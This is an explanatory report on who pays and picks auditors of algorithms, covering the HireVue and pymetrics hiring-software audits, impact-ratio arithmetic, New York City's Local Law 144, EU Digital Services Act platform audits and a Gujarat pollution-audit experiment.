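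Outsiders may not know which models the laws cover. California uses computing power as its test, which is more objective than a company's own opinion of whether a model is "frontier", but in the 2025 transparency index only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed how much they used for their final training run.

SB 53 sensibly punishes companies for concealing or misrepresenting a risk, but not for publishing a bad test result. This removes some of the legal danger of being honest, although customers could still sue under other laws.

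Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. In California, the Midas Project's complaint about the Astra models is an accusation by a campaign group, and only the state's attorney general can sue a company under SB 53.

The complaint was possible because OpenAI had made a specific commitment to publish risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, as Forlini reports. Outsiders could compare that commitment with what the company released. But if the attorney general starts punishing broken promises, companies will also have a reason to promise less, because SB 53 lets them write the framework they must follow.

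## HireVue and pymetrics: two audits bought by makers of hiring software

Readers of a system card mostly have to trust the company's account of its own tests, but an audit lets an outsider check that account. In 2020 two American makers of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, each paid for such a check. Both had a commercial reason to do so. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued in the institution's *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that employers struggle to tell which hiring software discriminates least because every vendor claims its models are unbiased.

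HireVue's auditors read its documents and interviewed people. The pymetrics auditors examined its source code and data.

### The four-fifths guideline

Both audits relied on a test from hiring guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. The test compares groups by selection rate, the share of a group's candidates who pass. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

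If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass, the selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. Under the guideline, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a sign that the procedure harms a group. At least 40 women would have had to pass for the ratio to reach 0.80.

With few candidates, a low ratio may be due to chance. If 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women pass, the ratio is again 0.70, but a gap of three people could easily be luck. Both companies therefore also tested for statistical significance.

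A good impact ratio is not evidence that a test finds good employees. A lottery among thousands of applicants would usually produce a ratio close to 1 without measuring anyone's ability to do the job.

### What HireVue asked ORCAA to examine

HireVue had more than 700 customers, including Delta, Hilton and Unilever, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Candidates recorded answers to interview questions on a webcam, and many also played games designed to measure mental abilities. The most controversial part of the software analysed their faces. In 2019 a HireVue executive said that 10% to 30% of competency scores could be tied to facial analysis. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the fairness expert on the company's advisory board, resigned that year over HireVue's reluctance to stop analysing faces.

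In April and May 2020 HireVue had its software audited by ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her criticism of algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, a set of ready-made tests for students and other people early in their careers. The software gave each candidate eight scores, for qualities such as communication, adaptability and problem solving, and ranked the candidates. The top candidates went on to an in-person interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

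ORCAA described its audit as "an extended conversation". It asked HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neurodivergent candidates how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. It then helped HireVue rank these concerns and plan a response to the most serious ones.

This approach uncovered a problem that the impact ratio might not have shown. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, because they contained too little speech or the sound was poor. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap. The change made candidates' treatment more uniform, but ORCAA gave no figures on how those who gave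 short answers then scored, so it is unclear whether it helped them.

ORCAA disclosed what its audit left out. The audit did not cover custom assessments, which HireVue built for particular employers to predict results such as sales or performance ratings. ORCAA recorded people's worries about facial analysis and HireVue's plan to phase it out, but did not test the feature. It checked that the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but did not examine whether candidates with high scores did better at work. If the reviewers were biased, software that closely matched their scores could be just as biased.

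According to VentureBeat, ORCAA's report contained no analysis of HireVue's code or training data. ORCAA also took the company's word for which fixes it had made. HireVue separately commissioned an industrial psychologist to audit its assessments (HireVue, 2020).

### What HireVue announced

ORCAA's main finding was that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", referring to the ready-made tests it had examined. In its press release, HireVue (2021) replaced "the" with "[HireVue]", which turned a finding about one type of test into a finding about its assessments in general.

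HireVue also called the case "representative", although ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. When The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) raised the matter, HireVue replied that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates took. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness. Choosing such a case is a sensible way to find problems, but a poor basis for conclusions about all the company's products.

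The same press release announced that HireVue had stopped including facial analysis in new assessments. HireVue described this as a separate decision, but a hurried reader could easily have thought the auditors had examined the technique or caused its removal. HireVue was still using facial analysis in some older assessments and would remove it only as each came up for annual review.

Anyone who wanted to compare the publicity with the report had to accept a legal agreement before downloading the report. Engler accepted. In a Fast Company article, which Jonathan Low reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (2021), he accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. But he could not quote the supporting passages, because he had agreed not to share the report. O'Neil declined to comment. Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the company had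 not mischaracterised the results.

The press release's wording reached buyers of hiring software. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, written for human resources managers, repeated the "work as advertised" line and the word "representative", but added that the audit was not comprehensive.

ORCAA answered a narrow question and stated the limits of its answer on the first two pages of its report. The public heard that HireVue's assessments were fair, which would naturally include the custom assessments and facial analysis that worried critics. Even with an honest and competent auditor, HireVue could present a narrow finding as a broad endorsement without having the report changed, because it chose the question and wrote the announcement.

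Liz O'Sullivan had left Clarifai over its Pentagon work and co-founded Arthur, which monitored AI for bias. She told The Markup that using a thoughtful analysis as marketing undermined the whole field. ORCAA's Jacob Appel attributed the complaints to weak regulation. He suggested requiring companies to disclose audits of their algorithms, just as listed companies must publish their accounts.

### Inside the pymetrics code

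Applicants assessed by pymetrics played twelve short computer games based on psychological experiments. The employer's staff had played them first, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the high performers from other players. It recommended applicants who played like those high performers, and usually did not recommend those who scored below the 50th percentile.

Before using a model, pymetrics tested it on a group of earlier players, typically more than 10,000, who had disclosed their sex and ethnicity. If the impact ratio was below 0.80, the company looked for another model.

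In March 2020 pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University in Boston for an audit led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson. The university's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* set two conditions for passing. Every model that pymetrics considered ready for use had to reach an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for gender and racial groups, and pymetrics could not use any model that fell below that ratio.

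Within that scope, the auditors chose their own tests and did not reveal them to pymetrics in advance. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues investigated five questions in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

1. Did the code calculate the impact ratio correctly, for both sexes and for five racial and ethnic groups?
2. Did the models use a person's sex or race directly?
3. Could an employer supply distorted data and trick the software into approving a biased model?
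4. Did pymetrics have safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
5. Did the way pymetrics prepared its data, especially how it filled gaps, make the fairness test misleading?

The pymetrics auditors had far better access than ORCAA. They received internal manuals, source code and the working files for seven real models. Five of the seven were randomly selected from recent projects, although pymetrics made the selection itself. The auditors also had the training and test data for one model. They watched a pymetrics employee build and release a model to check that the company used the code they had seen.

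The software passed the audit. The code calculated the ratio correctly, and the models did not use sex or race. When the auditors tested the software on invented data for workforces made up largely of white men, it either produced a model that met the guideline or failed to produce one. An employee could technically have released a model without testing it for bias. To prevent this, pymetrics made staff complete a checklist of more than 100 questions for each model and had a colleague review the answers.

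On the fifth question, the auditors found that Black players were missing more data than other groups, and that pymetrics filled every gap with the median value for all players. Of the seven methods the auditors compared, this was the worst at reproducing the true values. But when they retested the company's model with the gaps filled in other ways, the impact ratio barely changed. An outsider who could only play the games could not have found this out.

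### Money and publication

The audit cost pymetrics $104,465, paid in three instalments. The money went to the university instead of directly to the auditors, and none of it depended on the result. The auditors say all of it arrived before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not have withheld payment over a bad report.

The contract allowed pymetrics to read any publication 30 days in advance and remove trade secrets, but not to edit the findings or otherwise block their release. If the auditors found a problem, pymetrics could start to fix it during the 30 days and have the repairs mentioned in the report. This is a reasonable compromise because it encourages the company to act quickly without letting it hide the original fault.

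Wilson also had to promise not to work for a competitor. The auditors posted that promise, the contract, the budget and their report to Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* page. At the company's request, they removed one section on how pymetrics trained its models.

The auditors were less careful about independence when they turned the report into an academic paper. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) had eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. According to a footnote, these four contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors called their work a "cooperative audit", which was more accurate than "third-party audit". Other researchers then signed an open letter objecting that pymetrics was advertising a peer-reviewed "third-party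 audit" even though it had paid for the audit and its own staff had helped write it up.

### What the pymetrics audit left out

The auditors did not investigate whether the games measured people's abilities or predicted job performance. They said that, as computer scientists, they lacked the expertise. The company showed them confidential results from its own studies of the games, and they urged it to publish those results.

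This is a large omission for anyone the software rejects. A model could pass the entire audit while rejecting the best candidates, as long as it did so at similar rates for men and women and for each racial group. The impact ratio also does not show whether scores are equally accurate for different groups. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge in their audit report that job seekers may care more about this.

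The auditors also agreed not to test combined groups such as Black women, because the federal categories do not include them. Mitchell and colleagues had recommended testing such groups in their proposal for model cards. According to the audit paper, the company was interested in the idea but feared a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulations did not require.

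Clients could request a different fairness measure or other changes to their models, and the audit did not cover these versions. The one model that the auditors studied in full met the guideline at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so the result gave no assurance to an employer who wanted to interview only the top 10%.

### A better ratio from the same decisions

An impact ratio depends on whose results go into it. Imagine that a company uses the same software to fill two jobs.

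| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales job | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Office job | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | 0.85 |

The figure for the sales job falls short of the guideline, but the combined figure meets it. Combining the figures doesn't change any decisions, including those about the 65 women who failed the sales test.

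Pooling can even hide a low ratio in every job. Suppose 160 of 200 men and 144 of 240 women pass for one job, while 40 of 200 men and 24 of 160 women pass for another. The ratio is 0.75 for each job. Across both jobs, 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women pass, which gives a ratio of 0.84. The combined ratio is higher because more women than men applied for the job with the higher pass rate.

The choice of sample can have the same effect. If a model passes 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.70. If the same model passes 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women in a sample of earlier players, the ratio is 0.84, even though the results for real applicants haven't changed.

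According to its manuals, pymetrics calculated the ratio separately for each job and location, which guards against pooling, but left out any group that made up less than 2% of the data, since figures for very small groups are unreliable. Its tests before release used earlier players, not the people applying for the job. The company told the auditors that it later rechecked its models on real applicants and withdrew any that failed. The auditors did not examine those checks, which would have been the best evidence of what happened to applicants.

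Pooling can also be legitimate, because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful test. Polli has defended vendor-level audits, arguing that a change to her algorithm affects all her clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*. But a combined figure should come with separate figures for each job wherever there are enough applicants.

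### How common such terms are

The best evidence on other audits is *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people connected with the field, 56 of whom had worked on an audit of an AI system, and interviewed leading figures, including O'Neil and Polli.

The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work. Only seven provided any documentation, and four provided results. Several said that client confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing more.

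Auditors also had little power to make companies act on their findings. Of 43 who described what they lacked, 28 needed a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 needed the power to require changes before release. About 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company did not make, but one rejected recommendation was enough to put an auditor in this group, so the figure does not mean that companies ignore most advice. The sample was also small and mostly American, but the answers suggest that HireVue's terms were closer to normal than those pymetrics accepted.

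Engler attributes such problems partly to money. An accounting firm that overlooks a fraud may lose clients and face lawsuits, but an auditor who overlooks discrimination in hiring software will probably never be found out, because rejected applicants see only their own results. He also observes that the more thorough of the two audits came from academics with other sources of income. But two cases are too few to separate the effect of money from that of the auditors' skills or access.

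Companies still draw broad conclusions from narrow audits. Harver, which took over pymetrics, published BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), which covers an audit of its games platform required by a New York City law. Harver wrote that the findings indicated "compliance with bias audit requirements, ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". BABL AI checked compliance with those requirements, and the claim that the tools are fair and unbiased goes well beyond that.

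Candidates are in a weak position to question such claims. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) tells candidates who want to challenge a hiring decision to take it up with the employer, because HireVue does not make the decision. This is logical, but the employer may know little about the software beyond what HireVue has told it. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 86% of respondents held both the vendor and its client responsible for harm.

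### Access needs consent

Defenders of these audits can reasonably say that the alternative was no audit. No law required HireVue or pymetrics to let auditors in, and ORCAA gave HireVue credit for volunteering. O'Sullivan told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that many legal teams believe they are safer not knowing how much their models discriminate.

Companies have some reason to fear that checking for bias will hurt their reputations. Amazon discovered that an experimental hiring tool discriminated against women and abandoned it, but when journalists found out, the public mostly remembered that Amazon had built a sexist algorithm. Engler suggests that Amazon's reputation might have fared just as well if it had never checked. An auditor who insists on publishing everything may not be given access.

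Wilson and colleagues also defend taking the company's money. They argue that if people trusted only unpaid audits, few researchers could afford to do them, and graduate students would work without pay.

Consent does not guarantee good access, however. In the 2022 survey, 58% of auditors under contract said they lacked data or technical information they needed, compared with 50% of those without one, though the groups were too small for the difference to mean much. The pymetrics auditors got their access because they negotiated for it before the work began.

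The need for consent also excuses some restrictions better than others. A company has good reason to protect its source code and its applicants' personal data, but much less reason to stop readers from quoting an eight-page report that it already quotes in its own advertising. By the time HireVue imposed that condition, pymetrics had signed a contract that protected its code and left the auditors free to publish a bad result.

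## Audits required by law but bought by the audited company: New York City and the European Union

HireVue and pymetrics could have refused to be audited, and each agreed with its auditor what the audit would cover. A company that is legally required to get an audit can't refuse, and the law may limit its say over what the audit covers. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to undergo an outside audit every year. Under both laws, the company that must get the audit still chooses and pays the auditor.

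### The New York law, step by step

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces it, then wrote detailed rules and twice postponed the start. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that fill jobs in the city.

1. The employer decides whether the law covers its software. A covered tool uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce something simple, such as a score or a ranking, and must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules it does so only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.
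2. An independent auditor tests the tool at least once a year. The auditor calculates the impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women, which the pymetrics audit left out. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often members of each group score above the median.
3. The employer posts a summary of the results on its website.
4. The employer tells candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability.
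5. An employer that breaks these rules risks a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no score that a tool must reach, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply. Federal discrimination law still applies, though, and under it a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. An employer that complies with the city law may therefore give evidence to people who want to sue it. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum fine under the city law at $547,500 a year and point out that a federal case can cost much more. The true maximum is uncertain because the city law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advertisement or per applicant.

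*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes an independent auditor under New York City's rules as an expert with no financial stake in the tool's success or the employer's profits. The audit fee does not count as such a stake. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave many practical details to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

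### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched 391 employers' websites for these audits, as a job seeker might. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings, wrote to the employers, and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates in total. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

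Nobody knows how many of these employers had to publish an audit, so the 5% figure is not a compliance rate. An employer without a visible audit might not use such software, or might use it in a way the law doesn't cover. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also be withholding a bad audit, or have posted a good one where the students didn't look. Outsiders cannot tell which of these employers are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

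Much of the uncertainty comes from the scope test, which depends on both what the software does and how an employer uses it. Two employers could license the same program, and only the one that weighted its score more than any other factor would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

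In public comments on the rules, civil society groups asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the words, and the city kept them. People who knew how the law was drafted told Groves and colleagues that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

The law changed some employers' behaviour anyway. One told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. The law did constrain these employers in a sense, although not because of anything an auditor found. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law does not require data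 on how fairly people make the same decisions without software.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They spent hundreds of hours searching, partly because they knew of no central public list. Some employers and auditors had also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

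In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, which counts against the prediction that companies will not publish unflattering results from audits they pay for. Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, but they counted individual ratios in a smaller and earlier set of reports. The 53% includes any audit with even one low ratio, however many ratios it reported.

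The worst results may still be missing from the posted audits. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with low ratios for two groups before the Cornell search began, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

The published ratios are also less certain than they look, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. Without those 20, the ratio for women is 0.80. It would fall to 0.67 if all 20 were women who failed (40 of 120 women pass) and rise to 1.00 if all 20 were women who passed (60 of 120).

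Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is unlikely, because the missing applicants would all have to belong to one group. If the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

Most of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. In at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which will usually make a tool look fair regardless of how it treats real people.

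The rules also let employers rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools, and some of the results were identical. Gerchick and colleagues think the identical results probably came from the same underlying analyses. This may be legal, but someone who applies to JetBlue wants to know how the software treats JetBlue's applicants, and cannot tell how much of the data came from those applicants.

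### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with the law, including auditors, lawyers and consultants who prepare companies for an audit. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well. One compared it to "the first pancake", which usually fails but has to come before the better ones.

Auditors had trouble getting data. New York can regulate employers in the city but usually not the software vendors, which often control the data. An employer therefore had to persuade its vendor to cooperate with an audit that might embarrass the vendor. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and took a "very hard stance" to get the data. Others ran into non-disclosure agreements between the vendor and the employer.

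The same auditor said the rules gave so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors reported that people in the industry still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is roughly evenly split.

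The interviewees also disagreed about what independence requires. Some thought an auditor could also advise the client on reducing bias, and one said working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. Others thought an independent auditor should give no advice. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but interviewees found no equally clear rule in Local Law 144. A few early audits involved no outsider because the employer had decided that another of its own departments was independent enough.

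Still, the law gave some companies a reason to examine software they had barely thought about. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, from denying the results to accepting them. Another said employees began to see they could have a say in how their company used AI. These benefits depend on the employer's goodwill, because an auditor cannot make anyone repair a biased tool or stop using it.

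### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city mostly waited for complaints, but people who wanted to complain had trouble reaching the right office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer they were reporting, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting. The firm sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

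The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. These violations were not proven, but the large gap suggests that the department's reviews were superficial. Its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

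Even a perfect review of these 32 companies would have missed the larger problem, employers that had published no audit. The companies' names came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so the city was checking only companies that had made some effort to comply.

The Comptroller's staff concluded that the law gave the city power to investigate on its own initiative, but that the department rarely used it. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the city no such power.

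The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because the department had hardly looked for violations. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records and more thorough investigations, with interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

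The department has since become more aggressive overall. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner around the start of 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased its budget and staff. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their AI tools, including those they use for hiring. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

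More inspectors could catch many of the defective audits that the department overlooked. But they would find it harder to act against an employer that says it gives a score little weight, because they would have to establish how its recruiters make decisions.

### Europe's yearly audit of the largest platforms

The DSA's audit duty covers far fewer and much larger companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 of the DSA requires each one to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

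The audit covers most of a platform's duties under the act. For example, a platform must explain how its recommender systems select and rank what users see. It must also assess every year whether its service creates "systemic risks", such as threats to public health, elections or fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them.

Article 37 is more specific than the New York law about the auditor's independence.

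- **Other services:** the auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- **Length of engagement:** the same firm may not do these audits for a platform for more than ten consecutive years.
- **Fees:** the fee may not depend on the result.

These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but still let one firm audit both a platform's accounts and its algorithms. Ten years is also long enough for the platform to become a valuable client. The Commission's detailed rules add a requirement to verify the auditor's abilities and independence, but the platform itself has to do this, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

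The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has one month to adopt a report on how it will make them. The platform may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any alternative steps it has taken. The platform must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information.

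### Severe overall, lenient on the main risks

The first 19 platforms and search engines published their audits in late 2024. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025).

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the 19 audit reports as "negative", but this includes qualified opinions, in which an auditor finds that a company complied except on particular points. A platform has many duties under the act, so one with a negative report may still have met most of them.

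The auditors were much more lenient on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are central to the act. Only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative opinion on any of these duties. Most of the other opinions were "positive" or "positive with comments".

Albert read all 19 reports and found that the auditors had mainly checked procedures. They asked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure, but seldom whether the assessment was sound. Michael Power had described the same habit in British auditing in the 1990s.

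A platform must carry out an extra risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this. None of them said whether the platform should already have done one for a particular feature, which would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

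Other researchers reached similar conclusions. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for seeming reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially those from recommender systems. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the same round of audits and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

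The auditors have a partial excuse, because the law was new and nobody had settled what makes a good assessment of systemic risk. Financial auditors can rely on detailed standards that took decades to develop. But if auditors accept whatever procedure a platform has written, the platform in effect sets the standard for its own audit.

Auditors gave no opinion on some of the risk duties for four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) because the Commission was already investigating them. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong, had advised its members to withhold an opinion in many such cases, arguing that the Commission might have important evidence the auditor had not seen.

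This is a poor reason for giving no opinion, because an auditor can judge the evidence it has and state its limits, as ORCAA did with HireVue. Albert suspects that the firms were really worried about their own liability if the Commission later contradicted them. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the law allows auditors to withhold opinions in this way.

### X replaces its auditor

X had hired FTI Consulting, which did not follow the industry group's advice. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks, but FTI gave opinions on those duties anyway.

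FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's analysis of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risks, although leaving such posts up may also create risks.

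X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. In its published response, it cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO for the second audit. BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, withheld its opinion on the duties the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits by late November 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

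X may have had other reasons for the change, and some European audit laws require companies to change auditors periodically. But Article 37 does not prevent a platform from dropping an auditor after a bad report. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor who hopes to be hired again may be lenient. Economists have tested this problem in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

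On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission found that X's paid "blue checkmark" deceived users and exposed them to scams, that its advertising archive was not transparent enough, and that the company had not given researchers proper access to public data.

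The fine concerned transparency, while FTI's negative opinions concerned X's duties on systemic risks, which the Commission was still investigating. The decision so neither confirmed nor contradicted those opinions. FTI's report also did not prompt the case, which the Commission had opened almost a year before X published the audit. The Commission bases such decisions on its own legal findings, although an audit can provide background.

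### Which differences between the laws matter

The clearest advantage of the European law is that the Commission decides which platforms need an audit. All 19 platforms in the first group published one, and if any had not, anyone could have seen that it had broken the law. Wright and colleagues suggest that New York could achieve something similar by covering any software that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it. They also want employers to file their audits in one public place.

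A right of access also helps, but only to a limited extent. The DSA obliges a platform to give its auditor all relevant data, allow visits to its premises and answer questions, so the auditor does not have to negotiate for access, as auditors in New York did with reluctant suppliers. When X failed to produce an assessment, FTI could report the failure. But the other auditors had the same rights and mostly used them to check procedures.

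Under the duty to respond, X gave an explanation but did not change its conduct. New York requires less, since an employer there can publish a terrible result without comment. X publicly gave specific reasons for refusing, which the Commission, researchers and journalists can challenge.

The most important difference is the regulator. The Commission can investigate a platform without waiting for an audit and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission took two years to fine X, but it reached its own conclusions while X was choosing a new auditor. New York's department could also investigate without a complaint but rarely did. When it reviewed published audits, it missed most of the potential violations.

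Audits are useful even with a strong regulator, since the Commission cannot examine every duty of every platform each year. But its investigations have given auditors an excuse to withhold their opinions on the most disputed duties. The Commission could tell auditors that an open investigation is no excuse, but it had not done so by December 2025.

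## Gujarat: a field experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had three of the country's five most polluted rivers in the late 2000s. Since 1996, its plants with high pollution potential have had to get an outside environmental audit every year. As in New York and the European Union, each company originally chose and paid its own auditor. In 2009, the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, worked with four economists to test a different arrangement.

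*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence that an auditor's terms of employment affect what the auditor reports, because the researchers randomly chose which plants would keep the usual system.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Auditors had to visit each plant in three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the board. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row (the EU's DSA allows ten), and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

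Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory tests at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Companies then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them, but they lost.

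### Four changes at half the plants

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The usual system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers and the board made four changes.

1. Random assignment: the researchers drew lots to decide which auditor each plant had to use.
2. A fixed fee: auditors received 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant from a central pool, whatever they reported. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
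3. Random re-checks: staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings at the same spots, usually within two weeks and without warning the plant.
4. Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

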